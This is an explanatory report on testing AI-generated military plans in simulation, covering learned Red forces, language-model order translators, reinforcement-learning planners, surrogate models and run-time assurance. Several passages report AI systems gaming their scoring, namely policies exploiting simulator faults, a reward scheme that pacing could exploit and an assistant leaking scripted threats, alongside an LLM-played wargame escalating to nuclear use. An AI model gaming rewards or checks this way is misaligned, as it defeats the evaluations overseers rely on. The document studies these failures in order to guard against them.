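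| Boats at several points by night | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

If the intelligence officers give the three moves probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the existing bridge has the best average, at 0.74 against 0.69 for the feint and 0.63 for the boats. But Red will probably move its reserve if it sees a whole brigade gather at the bridge. If that sight raises the probability of a move to the bridge to 0.8 and lowers the other two to 0.1 each, the average for the existing bridge drops to 0.46. Red's probabilities therefore have to depend on the plan, and the best way to do this is to let the simulated Red react to what it detects. A commander who distrusts all such probabilities might choose the boats, because they have the best worst-case result.

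Red does not react in this way in the Swedish system. Its platoons follow routes from a 2003 demonstration until Blue defeats them, whatever happens in the fighting. Blue may regroup after each fight it wins. The program tries up to 40 random regroupings for every remaining platoon and keeps the best. Under these conditions, Schubert and colleagues found that seven Blue platoons were enough to stop 16 Red ones, although only two of the 51 clusters of plans contained a winning plan. Seven might well be too few against an enemy that could change its route.

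Frazer-Nash's tool, Red Force Response, takes a Blue plan and learns how Red could defeat it. In one scenario, Blue armour protected by air defences advanced on two bridges, and Red aircraft had to destroy the armour before it reached them. The trained Red won 91% of 200 evaluation campaigns, while a human user's plan for Red won 27%. In a coastal scenario in Command, where Blue followed a fixed plan, the best version of Red won 85% of 500 campaigns. Red's aircraft learned to wait for one another at the edge of the air defences' range and attack together.

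For a Blue staff, such a result is a useful warning that their plan has a serious weakness. It is much weaker evidence that the program plans better than officers do, because Chance and colleagues compared the program with a single human plan, and Blue didn't learn from its defeats.

A language model can play Red too, but its instructions may matter as much as its training. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, in War on the Rocks, describes a wargame in which AI played two nuclear-armed states in a border crisis. The players avoided war when they set their own aims, but the crisis turned nuclear after the designers told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms. The designers ran each version only a few times and say they can't separate the possible causes. Even so, a staff that uses a language model as Red should record the objective the model was given next to the plan's score.

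### What the score rewards

Schubert and colleagues use a score in which lower is better:

score = *R* + 0.2 × (Blue's losses) − 0.1 × (Red's losses)

Here *R* is the combat value of the Red force that is left at the end and could break through, on a scale where a full armoured battalion counts as 1. The formula's third term, Red's losses, counts the first one again, because those losses are Red's starting strength minus *R*. Without the constants, the score is 1.1*R* − 0.2*B*, where *B* is Blue's remaining combat value. The search will therefore accept up to 5.5 units of extra Blue losses to stop one more unit of Red. That could be right for the last defence of a capital and wrong for a battalion that has to fight again the next day. A commander could judge the ratio of 5.5 at once, but would learn little from the weights 0.2 and 0.1.

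In Frazer-Nash's air scenario, a Red unit earned a point for each Blue unit it destroyed. If Red destroyed all of Blue's armour, each surviving Red unit earned another point. A small running penalty encouraged decisive action. Red received no penalty for losing an aircraft, though that aircraft could earn no further rewards. Chance and colleagues noted that the program took risks that a real Red commander might find unacceptable, as one would expect from this scoring.

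### When the simulation tests a different plan

The test also assumes that the simulation runs the plan the planner proposed. The feint at the bridge would break this assumption if the simulation had commands to move, attack and defend but none to feint. If the translation software chooses "attack", the feinting force fights until it is destroyed, and the plan's score includes losses that nobody intended. If it chooses "move", the force drives up to the bridge and stops. And if the simulated Red reacts only to being shot at, the feint can't draw Red's reserve away in any run. The staff would see a low score beside the words "feint at the bridge" and might drop a good plan that the simulation never tested.

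Ordinary military language can also be too imprecise for a simulation. "Hold the bridge" could mean defending it to the end or delaying the enemy there for a few hours. Written orders also leave many details to subordinates, but a simulation needs an exact route, speed and start time for every unit. At the US Naval War College, players traditionally write orders and human adjudicators carry them out as "competent subordinate commanders", according to Compton, Sampson and Mroszczyk in *Rethinking Wargame Design and Analysis in the Modern Age*. An adjudicator who doesn't understand an order can ask what it means, whereas translation software is more likely to insert a default value and continue.

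Small error rates add up here too. If software translates 98% of orders correctly (an invented figure) and its errors are independent, a plan with 20 orders has about a one-in-three chance of containing at least one mistake.

*GenWar Sim*, from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), depends on this step. It connects language models to AFSIM, a military simulation framework, so that people can use AFSIM in ordinary language. NextGen Defense calls the tool a "translator" that converts instructions into the detailed inputs AFSIM needs. APL says that even novices can explore courses of action this way. Novices would gain the most from such a tool, but they are also the least likely to notice if AFSIM has received a different plan from the one they described.

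A translation error is safest when it stops the run. In the experiment by Price and colleagues, a language-model assistant confirmed that more armed units were available when there was only one. It also put a site's main entrance on the north side, where there was water. If a planner orders a unit that doesn't exist, the simulation can reject the order, and somebody will look into it. If the software instead repaired such orders automatically, for instance by substituting the nearest real unit, it would change the plan without alerting anyone.

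Staff can guard against these errors by having separate software write the simulation's orders back into plain language, so that an officer can compare them with the original plan. The language model that did the translation shouldn't also write this version, since it may repeat the same mistake. The display should also list everything the translator added or left out. If the simulation can't represent an essential part of a plan, the display should mark the plan as untested, not as a failure. Before staff use the translator, developers can measure its error rate on plans that experts have translated by hand.

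A planner that searches in the simulation's own terms avoids the problem at the start. The units in Frazer-Nash's scenarios had five possible actions: move one two-kilometre cell north, south, east or west, or use a weapon. Such a plan leaves nothing for software to misinterpret, but officers still have to translate the result into real orders at the end. The best Swedish plan for seven platoons puts five infantry platoons in box 12, but it doesn't specify which slope they should occupy, and the simulation ignored terrain and weather. A company commander would have to make such choices without any evidence from the runs.

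### What developers have tested and what they have announced

Price and colleagues tested a language-model system with human participants, but the system did not try out its suggestions in simulation before showing them. It connected three OpenAI models to GESI, a constructive simulation from the company CAE. One model drafted a complete plan at the start, another turned the plan into a suggested next step whenever the situation changed, and a third answered questions. Participants guarded a sensitive site with a drone, a patrol boat, a security guard, an armed unit and an emergency vehicle. GESI displayed the situation and carried out their orders.

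The ten participants were CAE employees without military experience. When they faced 14 threats, some at the same time, they investigated 84% without the assistant and only 67% with it. They resolved about the same share either way, 42% without it and 41% with it. The likely reason is that they spent around a fifth of their time looking at the assistant and about a quarter less time than before on the simulation, as measured by eye tracking. The researchers judged most of the suggestions credible but did not measure their accuracy. Newer models and a better display might help more, and trained officers might use the assistant differently. It would still draw attention away from the simulation, so a tested shortlist would have to help enough to justify that.

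The assistant could also reveal threats that hadn't happened yet, because its first model had processed the scenario files. The developers added instructions against this, with mixed success. A similar leak in a propose-and-test loop would ruin the test, because the planner could tailor its plan to the enemy's scripted actions.

Harradon and colleagues tested their planner on standard control problems and on a version of the computer game StarCraft II to which they had added naval forces and support functions. They report a much smaller set of actions to search, plans that people can interpret, and a surrogate model that runs about 10,000 times faster than real time. These are real engineering gains, but they don't show whether the plans are better than a military staff's plans.

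The same is true of SCEPTER as a whole. Charles River Analytics, Parallax and BAE Systems won contracts for it in 2023. European Security & Defence's *DARPA contracts BAE Systems to develop advanced autonomy system* (2023) describes a three-year plan in two phases, with $8.3 million for BAE's part. The programme manager, Aaron Kofford, told Breaking Defense that year that the work was still at the "can this possibly work?" step, and that military planners would judge whether the outputs were useful. DARPA has since reported the speeds and numbers of agents given above. DARPA says it aims to produce strategies that can compete with those of human planners, but its account of the programme does not compare them.

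In March 2025, Johns Hopkins APL's *Generative AI Wargaming Promises to Accelerate Mission Analysis* (2025) described GenWar as a capability still in development. That October, Johns Hopkins APL (2025) announced GenWar Lab, which, according to Army Times, would open in 2026 and offer AI agents as staff advisers or enemy leaders. ExecutiveGov's *Johns Hopkins APL Launches GenWar Lab to Advance AI-Driven Wargaming* adds that the lab combines GenWar Sim with a tool for tabletop exercises and will explore further concepts. In its description of GenWar Sim, APL promises fast exploration and traceable decisions but gives no figures for the accuracy of translation or the quality of the plans.

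Two designs from 2026 have even less public evidence to support them. The programme of the simulation conference ITEC (2026) lists a talk from the company MASA on a "two-tier AI architecture" meant to reduce operators' work in exercises and prepare a simulation for analysing courses of action. The listing reports no test. Park and colleagues propose a complete architecture, from reading the order to recommending a plan, but leave validating it through simulation to future work.

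They consider rule-based simulations too simple for modern war and want to replace them with AI models trained on doctrine, historical combat data and the plans favoured in tactical discussions. Such a model might well capture things that written rules miss. But if the planner has learned from the same doctrine and history, the two are much more likely to share errors, and a high score would be weaker evidence that a plan is good.

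## Planners trained in a simulation and networks that imitate one

Developers can use a simulation to train a planner by reinforcement learning, or to train a surrogate model that predicts the simulation's results. Either network also learns the simulation's mistakes, so a good score in that simulation is weak evidence that the network is right.

### Learning by repeated play

*AGAMOTTO* (Corbett, 2026) describes a prototype from the US Army Cyber Institute meant to recommend courses of action to squad and platoon leaders within six hours. In its first training task, two squads of about ten soldiers fight in a digital copy of a mock village at the Army's National Training Center in California. The state is the information the program receives at each moment, which here is only the positions of the squad and its objective. An action might be a shot or a short step in some direction. The policy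 is the network that turns a state into a probability for each action.

At first the actions are more or less random. After each one, the simulation returns a new state and a reward, and the training algorithm makes actions that led to high totals more likely. A battle ends when one squad is destroyed or after 5,000 decisions, and then the next one starts. The total that training tries to maximise is

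*G* = *r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …

where each *r* is a reward and γ, a number below 1, gives later rewards less weight.

Corbett's policy earns 5 points for destroying the enemy squad and loses 5 if its own is destroyed. Each enemy soldier killed adds 0.45 points, and each friendly soldier lost subtracts 0.50. A squad moving at random would rarely find the enemy, so the policy also earns 0.002 points for each decision that brings the squad closer and loses 0.0008 for each one that takes it farther away.

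Hints like these can backfire. On a literal reading of the figures, a squad that keeps stepping forward and back gains 0.0012 points per pair of steps. Over 5,000 decisions, it would gain 3 points before discounting, without firing a shot. An even fight in which the winner loses four soldiers is worth slightly less than zero on average, so pacing would be the better policy. Corbett also describes a small penalty for every step, and any penalty above 0.0006 would make pacing lose points. But the designer has to think of adding one, and most scoring rules are more complicated than this one.

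### What the experiments found

Some of the most favourable early results came from the US Army Research Laboratory. In *On games and simulators as a platform for development of artificial intelligence*, Goecks, Waytowich and colleagues (2021) simulated a brigade attack across a dry riverbed in a modified version of the computer game StarCraft II and in OpSim, a military planning tool. In OpSim, they trained a policy on 212,000 battles in 44 hours. Over 100 test battles, the policy lost an average of 0.4 units and destroyed 8.4 enemy units, while a commander program that military experts had written from doctrine lost about 4 and destroyed 5.4. It did this by sending in only its most powerful armoured units and keeping the vulnerable ones out of the fighting. In StarCraft II, another policy did slightly better than a human player, though that player fought only ten battles.

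Each of these policies faced a single scenario. A planner for real operations would meet a different situation every day, and *Mastering the Digital Art of War* (Black, 2024), from the Naval Postgraduate School, showed how much harder that is. Black used Atlatl, a deliberately simple wargame on a hexagonal grid. Blue gains a point for each point of damage to Red, loses one for each point it suffers, and gains 24 for every phase in which it holds the only city. Black trained a separate policy for each board size over 10 million steps of play from random starting positions, then tested it in 100,000 games against a simple script. For comparison, the script also played against itself.

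| Board | Average score of the learned policy | Average score of the script |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 181 | 50 |
| 5 × 5 | 225 | 124 |
| 6 × 6 | 88 | 125 |
| 8 × 8 | −395 | 131 |
| 12 × 12 | −909 | 129 |

These scores come from the better of two designs, in which the policy received full detail only for the area around its own unit. A policy that received full detail for the whole board did worse at every board size. Learning to play from one fixed starting position is evidently much easier than learning the whole game. In *Scaling Intelligent Agents in Combat Simulations for Wargaming* (Black and Darken, 2024), a policy trained on a single position beat the script even on a 10 × 10 board, by about 1,071 points to 814, after only 2 million steps.

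Black then divided the work between a learned "manager", which picked one of 49 areas for a group of three units, and scripts, which moved the units there and fought. The manager made a new choice only when all its surviving units had arrived, so it had far fewer decisions to learn. This hybrid averaged 490 points across five separately trained versions, while policies that controlled each unit directly averaged −603. The script's five listed results average 45, although the dissertation prints an average of −0.9. However, each version of the hybrid was trained on a cycle of ten starting positions and tested on the same ten. Black was unable to train a manager that beat the script on unlimited new positions.

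The final design had three levels, like a chain of command, and played on 20 × 20 boards with 9 to 27 units a side. At each level, networks predicted the final score for each of several scripted and learned behaviours, and the program used the one with the best prediction. At a single level, this method had beaten the best individual behaviour by 62.6%. The full hierarchy averaged a score of −949 over 10,000 games, while the simple script alone averaged 94.

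Black's tests of different variants suggest that much of the loss came from the mixture of behaviours at the lowest level. With scripts at the top two levels, replacing that mixture with the simple script raised the average score from −921 to −152. The hierarchical structure seems to have lowered the score too, since even the best hierarchy made entirely of scripts only reached −9. Black suspects that poor decisions at the top created unfamiliar situations lower down, and acknowledges not retuning the parts after joining them.

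Later work has not contradicted these findings. *A Hierarchical Hybrid AI Approach* (Black and Darken, 2025) presents the manager-and-script design again and states that reinforcement learning in combat simulations for wargaming has yet to surpass human or scripted players. Corbett instead proposes training a new policy for each mission, on the actual terrain and against the enemy described in the leader's order. This is sensible because policies do well on fixed situations, but the policy then depends heavily on the order being right. The simulator Corbett uses doesn't represent reconnaissance, so the policy can't learn to send two soldiers ahead to check. The system is still under development. In an early test, a simulated squad followed a route that a leader had drawn, which is useful for rehearsal but doesn't show that the policy plans well.

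### Why the training simulation is a poor judge

Training is a search through millions of actions for anything that raises the score. If a mistake in the simulation raises the score, the search may well find it, and training then reinforces the behaviour that exploits it. In early experiments at the Army Research Laboratory, a policy sent armoured units across terrain that was supposed to be impassable, because a fault in the simulator let them through. Goecks and colleagues warn that developers often miss such behaviour during training and discover it only when they study the finished policy closely. They found it essential to have tools for replaying the policy's battles. They also point out that a policy that finds loopholes can help developers repair the simulator.

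If a similar fault in a brigade's planning tool let simulated tanks cross an impassable ravine, a trained planner might win a hypothetical 95% of its test battles by sending them that way. Analysts who repeated the test with new random numbers would get about 95% again, because the fault would be present in every run. A staff officer could make the same mistake, but only by happening to choose that route. The trained planner would choose it because the fault makes it a good route in the simulation, where the enemy may well have left it unguarded.

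A bad score in the training simulation is more informative than a good one. Black's full hierarchy lost heavily in the game it had trained on, so there is little reason to expect it to do better elsewhere. A good score could come from sound tactics, from exploiting a loophole in the simulation, or from both, and the score alone doesn't show which.

Tests of general-purpose AI have a related problem. In June 2026 METR, which measures the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, found that its result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how it scored cheating.

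### Building a surrogate model

To build a surrogate of the river crossing simulation, analysts choose which inputs can vary, such as the number of boats, the hour of the attack and the strength of Red's reserve, and set a range for each. They run the full simulation on a sample of combinations and train a network to predict the outcome from the inputs. Then they test the network on runs held out of training. If it isn't accurate enough, they simulate more combinations and retrain it with the added results. *Digital Twin and Artificial Intelligence Incorporated With Surrogate Modeling* (2022) describes this cycle for energy systems.

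The held-out runs have to use combinations of inputs that are not in the training set. If analysts run each plan 50 times and put 40 of those runs in the training set and 10 in the test set, every plan in the test set is also in the training set, and the network's error on new plans will look much smaller than it is.

According to *Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems* (2025), surrogates often cut the computation a simulation needs by several orders of magnitude. In a non-military example from *HiPreNets* (2025), a network predicted a system's state five seconds ahead in 1.24 milliseconds, 238 times faster than the step-by-step calculation it replaced. To predict 20 seconds ahead, it had to run four times in a row, and was only 94 times faster. It gave none of the states in between, so it was useful only where the final state was all that mattered,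 and a commander usually also wants to know what happened on the way. Buyers should also check what a claimed speed is measured against, because "10,000 times faster than real time" compares the surrogate with a clock, and the full simulation may already run much faster than real time.

The training runs also take time. If one full run takes two minutes and the network needs 10,000 of them (these figures are also invented), 50 processors would take almost seven hours. That is longer than Corbett allows for the whole planning process, though a brigade with two days would have time for it. If the enemy then brings up a type of unit that none of the runs contained, some of the work must be redone.

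Neural networks aren't the only way to imitate a simulation. *Using Machine Learning to Emulate Agent-Based Simulations* (2020) compares the accuracy and training time of nine methods for imitating simulations in which many individuals follow their own rules, as units do in combat models. It mentions an older objection that neural networks don't allow for enough uncertainty about how the real simulator will behave, and responds that networks have improved a great deal since then. The objection still matters for decision support, because a prediction of 0.85 given without an uncertainty estimate looks the same whether a thousand similar runs support it or none do.

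### One surrogate and its errors

The networks that chose between behaviours in Black's hierarchy were limited surrogates. Each predicted the final score from a position in the game without playing the game out, assuming that each side would keep to a particular behaviour. Black did not build them to save time, but he did publish their errors.

For the twelve behaviours at the middle level, the average error was between 57 and 106 points, and the predictions accounted for 86% to 94% of the variation in scores. Black reports generating 18 million samples for each network, but the stated training, validation and test sets total 24 million, so the test data may not have been fully separate from the other sets. For the seven behaviours at the top level, the average error was between 408 and 690 points, and the predictions accounted for only 50% to 68% of the variation.

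Those top-level errors are much larger than the 53-point gap between the two best behaviours at that level, which averaged −391 and −444 points in their own tests. The networks for these behaviours were typically wrong by about 574 and 603 points. Part of this error comes from luck within a single game, which no network could predict and which would average out over many games. Even so, it isn't clear that the networks could distinguish between two such behaviours.

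The middle-level results look much better, but they include some very large misses. For one behaviour the average error was 70 points, while the root-mean-square error, which gives large misses more weight, was 165. The root-mean-square error would be only about 1.25 times the average error if the errors followed a bell curve, so most predictions must have been close and a few very wrong.

Some published accounts give even less information. *ASA* (Dantas, Costa and colleagues, 2022) describes the Brazilian Air Force's simulation environment and mentions a study that used machine learning to approximate its outcomes. The paper's summary of that study reports a significant saving in simulation time but doesn't give the approximation's error.

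### When a small average error misleads

Commanders often choose between plans based on how likely a rare event is under each. Suppose analysts test a surrogate on 10,000 held-out convoy runs, half on each of two routes. The convoy is destroyed in 50 runs on the first route and 200 on the second (invented figures). A surrogate that always predicts a safe arrival is right 97.5% of the time, but it rates the routes as equally safe even though convoys are destroyed four times as often on the second.

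Analysts can guard against this by reporting the error separately for runs that ended in failure and by adding more such runs to the training data. They then have to correct for the extra failures, or the surrogate will predict too many. They also need enough full runs to find the failures. It takes about 300 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a 1-in-100 event at least once. ASA can save time by stopping a batch of runs once its main measures have settled, but an average can settle long before the first failure appears.

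Sharp thresholds cause similar trouble. An attack that usually succeeds if the tanks reach the far bank before their fuel runs out will usually fail if they stop a kilometre short. A network trained to keep its average error low tends to smooth over this abrupt change, so it is least accurate for plans that only just work, as ambitious plans often do.

Like other networks, a surrogate returns an answer even for unfamiliar inputs, such as a Red reserve of eight companies when every training run had two to four. The full simulation might also get eight companies wrong, but it would at least move them, supply them and count their losses. Software can easily reject an input outside its training range, but unfamiliar combinations are harder to catch because each input may be within its range. With 20 inputs that can each be high or low, there are over a million combinations, and 10,000 training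 runs can cover at most 1% of them.

These errors become more dangerous when a planner searches for the plan with the highest predicted score. The search tends to select plans that the surrogate scores too highly, just as a trained policy tends to send tanks through a ravine they shouldn't be able to cross. The surrogate's average error on randomly chosen plans can therefore be much smaller than its error on the selected plan. The highest of many uncertain scores tends to be too high in any case, and a surrogate is fast enough to compare millions of plans.

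### Using them safely

Staff should therefore use the surrogate to screen plans and the full simulation to confirm the ones that survive. If the surrogate wrongly favours a bad plan, the full simulation can then expose the mistake, and the only loss is some computing time. As with SCEPTER's two stages, analysts should also run a sample of the rejected plans through the full simulation. Analysts can add the results of all these runs to the surrogate's training data. These results are especially valuable because they come from the region where the planner is searching.

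A planner trained in the full simulation also needs to be tested in a second simulation that different people built, with different code, terrain data and combat tables. A loophole in one is then less likely to exist in the other. If both load the same faulty map, tanks may cross an impassable ravine in both. The Army Research Laboratory could have done this kind of test, since it had the same scenario in two simulators, but it tested each policy only in the simulator it was trained in.

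Moving a policy between simulators takes some work. The laboratory's StarCraft II policy received map layers as images, while the OpSim policy received 17 numbers, such as fuel consumed and distance to the goal, so neither could have run in the other simulator without changes. Instead of adapting the policy, analysts can record the orders it gives in one battle and replay them in the second simulation. But fixed orders can't react to events, and that alone may lower the score.

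Analysts can usefully compare the trained planner's orders with a plan written by the staff, provided they replay both as fixed orders. Suppose the staff's plan succeeds in 70% of runs in the first simulation and 65% in the second, while the success rate of the planner's orders falls from 95% to 50%. The planner's much larger drop would strongly suggest that it had learned something peculiar to the first simulation. Analysts would still need evidence from outside both simulations, such as historical battles, to judge which was closer to reality.

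Analysts should vary the simulation's rules as well as its random numbers. If the observation post has a 0.3 chance per minute of detecting a passing column, its chance of detection over five minutes is 83%, and new random numbers change only the outcome of each run, not that chance. If the true figure per minute is 0.2, the chance over five minutes is 67%, and if it is 0.4, the chance is 92%. A plan that works at 0.3 but fails at 0.4 depends on a number that is probably an estimate. Analysts should also vary movement speeds, supply rates and the enemy's habits.

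Varying the rules during training also should keep a policy from relying on any one value. Goecks and colleagues recommend diverse training conditions for this reason but consider it an open question how much variety is needed. Variety also slows learning. Black chose ten starting positions because unlimited ones would have required much more training. Analysts who don't have time to train a policy on many versions of the rules can still test it on them, because testing takes hundreds of runs rather than the hundreds of thousands needed for training.

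## Calculating how much error the simulation removes

Developers who claim that a simulation "bounds" a learned planner's errors may mean that the software blocks plans that break a stated rule, that fewer bad plans reach the commander, or that they have calculated how likely the recommended plan is to fail. Blocking applies to every plan, however strange, but guarantees only that the plans that pass obey the rule. A lower share of bad plans is an average, so it guarantees nothing about the recommended plan. A probability of failure applies to that plan, but is valid only inside the simulation until analysts add an allowance for how the simulation differs from the real world.

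### Forbidding plans that break a rule

In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in an F-16 over Arizona during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues use this case in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) to introduce run-time assurance, which means checking a system's commands while it operates and replacing the dangerous ones.

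In the Simplex architecture, a form of run-time assurance, an unverified primary controller normally controls the machine. This controller can be a neural network or, as in the F-16, a person. A monitor switches control to a simple, verified backup just before recovery would become impossible. Engineers have to verify the monitor and the backup, but not the network, and they can replace the network later without verifying the other two again.

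The monitor has to act well before the system reaches a limit. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour can no longer brake in time to avoid hitting it. The car is safe only while its speed *v* satisfies *v*² ≤ 2*ad*, where *d* is the distance to the wall and *a* is the maximum deceleration. Similarly, a tank column with fuel for 80 kilometres will run out if the nearest fuel point is 100 kilometres away. A useful rule therefore requires the column to have enough fuel at every moment to reach the next fuel point.

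*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) applies a similar idea to policies that learn by trial and error. Developers write the safety rule in formal logic, and software uses the rule and a rough model of the environment to compute a "shield". The shield either gives the policy a list of safe actions to choose from or replaces an action that would break the rule, both during and after training. The software computes the shield by treating the problem as a game in which the shield must always have a safe action available, whatever the environment does. The shield therefore acts early, for example by slowing a car long before it reaches the edge of a cliff.

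A planning system can apply such checks to a whole plan before the commander sees it. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes similar checks for self-driving vehicles, which test whether a high-level command would still let the vehicle complete its checkpoints, avoid restricted areas and stay within its remaining budget. For the brigade at the river, software could reject any plan in which a column runs out of fuel, a unit moves faster than its vehicles can drive, or a helicopter enters closed airspace. No backup controller can take over from a bad plan, so the software has to return it to the planner or leave it off the list.

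Software can enforce these limits because they apply to the brigade's own orders, but the guarantee depends on the figures in the rule. If the rule assumes two litres per kilometre, it does not protect a column that burns three in mud. Hobbs and colleagues warn that safety guarantees derived from a model are invalid when the real system differs significantly from it. Engineers can assume the worst credible consumption, but the software will then reject some plans that would have worked.

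The Simplex architecture involves the same trade-off. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, explain that the backup controller's certified safe region limits how freely an unverified controller can operate. Their method constructs safe regions for current conditions while a mobile robot is running. They report that the robot stayed safe even when they deliberately introduced faults.

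### Why the enemy's reaction is different

Suppose the staff want to forbid any plan that lets Red's reserve reach the bridge before Blue's second battalion is across. Even if the software keeps Blue from starting late, Red's reserve could still get there too soon by starting early.

In principle, a shield could account for what an enemy might do, because its calculation already assumes a hostile environment. But Alshiekh and colleagues require the model of the environment to be conservative, meaning that it includes everything the real environment might do. For a car, physics keeps that list short, but an enemy may have moved the reserve last night, may own missiles that nobody knows about, or may have captured a copy of the plan. If the model includes all of these possibilities, probably no plan is safe and the shield forbids everything. If the model leaves one out, the safety guarantee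 no longer holds once the enemy does it.

Physics limits the enemy to some extent. If Red's reserve is 60 kilometres away and can't exceed 30 kilometres an hour on the local roads, it needs at least two hours to arrive. A rule can then require the second battalion to cross within two hours. But this guarantees only that the reserve won't arrive first, and only if the staff know where the reserve is. Red might instead shell the bridge, or wait until Blue has crossed and counterattack the next morning. The staff can only estimate how likely such reactions are.

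### The share of unsound plans that pass

When the simulation tests a plan against possible enemy reactions, it works as an imperfect filter. Call a plan unsound if it has a flaw that would probably make it fail in the real operation. Let *p* be the share of proposed plans that are unsound, *s* the share of those that the simulation catches, and *f* the share of sound plans that it wrongly rejects. Out of everything the planner proposes, a fraction *p*(1 − *s*) is unsound and passes, while a fraction (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*) is sound and passes. The share of unsound plans among those that pass is therefore

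*p*(1 − *s*) / [*p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)]

Suppose a planner proposes 1,000 plans, with *p* = 0.20, *s* = 0.90 and *f* = 0.10 (these figures are invented). The simulation rejects 180 of the 200 unsound plans and passes 20. It also rejects 80 of the 800 sound plans and passes 720. So 20 of the 740 plans that pass are unsound, or 2.7%, compared with 20% of those proposed.

Passing the simulation multiplies the odds that a plan is unsound by (1 − *s*)/(1 − *f*), here one ninth, so the odds fall from 1:4 to 1:36. The result also depends on the planner. On a difficult mission where 95% of drafts are unsound, the same simulation would pass 95 unsound plans and only 45 sound ones out of 1,000, so a plan that passed would have a 68% chance of being unsound. A developer who advertises a 90% catch rate without stating how many of the planner's drafts are unsound has not given enough information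 to calculate that chance.

This matters most for a planner that keeps drafting plans until one passes. With the first set of figures, 74% of drafts pass, so the planner seldom needs more than two or three. On the difficult mission, only 14% pass, and it needs about seven on average. The staff should be more suspicious of a plan that passes only after many rejections.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied the same problem in computer programming. They had language models write many programs for each task, checked them with a short set of tests, and then tested those that passed with a much larger set. Some programs that passed the short set were wrong, and weaker models produced more of these. Extra attempts could not make a program that passed the short set any more likely to be right. In many cases a weak model with unlimited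 attempts could not match a single attempt by a strong one.

The researchers also subtracted points for wrong programs that had passed. With this penalty, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even if computing was free. When a wrong program lost more points than a right one earned, the best number for a weak model could be zero, meaning it was better not to use the model. The same limit applies to a planner that resubmits plans to an imperfect simulation, although war plans differ from short programs and a staff has no larger set of tests to reveal its mistakes.

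Wrongly rejecting sound plans also does harm. Stroebl and colleagues consider wrong rejections a smaller problem than wrong approvals, because a program can keep generating answers until a correct one passes. This is reasonable if the simulation rejects sound plans more or less at random. But if it can't represent deception, it may reject every feint, and the commander will see only the plans that the enemy could most easily predict.

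Frequent false alarms can also make people abandon a system that works. According to Hobbs and colleagues, one pilot said during the development of Auto GCAS that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots switch it off. Its designers ranked doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot above preventing collisions, which helped pilots accept the system.

### Errors the planner and the simulation share

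The formula uses one catch rate for all unsound plans, which can hide a serious weakness. Suppose 50 of the 200 unsound plans use a ford that a flood washed away last winter. The planner and the simulation both use a map that still shows the ford, so the simulation catches none of these 50 plans. It catches 90% of the other 150, so 15 of those pass. In total, 65 of the 785 plans that pass are unsound, or 8.3%, about three times the earlier figure.

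The overall catch rate has dropped from 90% to 67.5%, but tests that use the same map won't reveal the drop. Improving the combat rules would help little. Even if better rules let the simulation catch all of the other 150 unsound plans, 50 of the 770 plans that passed (6.5%) would still be unsound. Correcting the map would bring that share back down to 2.7%.

Nobody has good figures on how often military planners and simulations share errors, but there is evidence about language models. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports an experiment in which ten copies of one model traded forecasts with one another. Their errors were so similar that the ten copies were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent forecasters. The market was right 67.6% of the time and a single copy 70.2%, a difference within the margin of error.

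Choosing models from different companies may not help much. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 568 questions and finds correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. These figures probably exaggerate the problem, because each model's error is measured against the same outcome. If something happens that nobody could have foreseen, all three models are wrong in the same direction even if they made no common mistake.

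*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) is more convincing because its measure adjusts for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. It finds that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable, so a second language model is a doubtful replacement for the simulation.

A simulation with written rules should make different mistakes from a neural network, which is one of the best reasons to use one. The advantage shrinks when both use the same map or intelligence estimate, or when a language model also plays Red. Stadelmann argues that anyone who can check an AI system's results independently must do so, but an officer who checks a route on the same map will also miss any flood damage the map doesn't show.

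To find possible sources of shared error, developers can list the data and assumptions behind each component and note which items appear on both lists. Analysts can then change those items one at a time, for instance by closing the ford, and rerun the leading plans. A plan that fails without the ford isn't necessarily bad, but someone should inspect the river before the brigade relies on the plan.

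### A probability of failure, inside the simulation and outside it

If the brigade's recommended plan succeeds in all 300 of its runs, it could still have a small chance of failure. If the plan has a probability *q* of failing in any one run, the chance of no failures in 300 independent runs is (1 − *q*)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *q* is about 0.01. Analysts can therefore give 1% as a 95% upper limit on the plan's failure rate inside the simulation.

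*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends a shortcut for this calculation to surgeons who report operations without complications. If an event has not occurred in *n* cases, and *n* is above 30, the upper limit on its probability is about 3/*n*.

Staff can also use what they already know about similar plans. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues for including all the available information instead of relying on a deliberately conservative rule. Suppose, again with invented figures, that earlier experience counts as much as 20 runs with two failures. Combining it with the 300 successful runs raises the upper limit to about 1.5%.

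These limits describe the simulation, which will differ from the real world by what is called the model discrepancy. If this discrepancy could add up to 5 percentage points to the plan's failure rate (an invented figure), the upper limit on the real-world failure rate is about 6%. Running the simulation more times lowers only the part of that limit that comes from chance.

| Runs without a failure | Upper limit inside the simulation | Upper limit in the world |
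|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 6% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 5.01% |

Research on robots shows more precisely what such an allowance contains. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (2026) divides the gap between simulation and reality into differences in the starting state and in how the situation changes at each step. It measures both by total variation distance, the largest difference between two models' probabilities for the same event.

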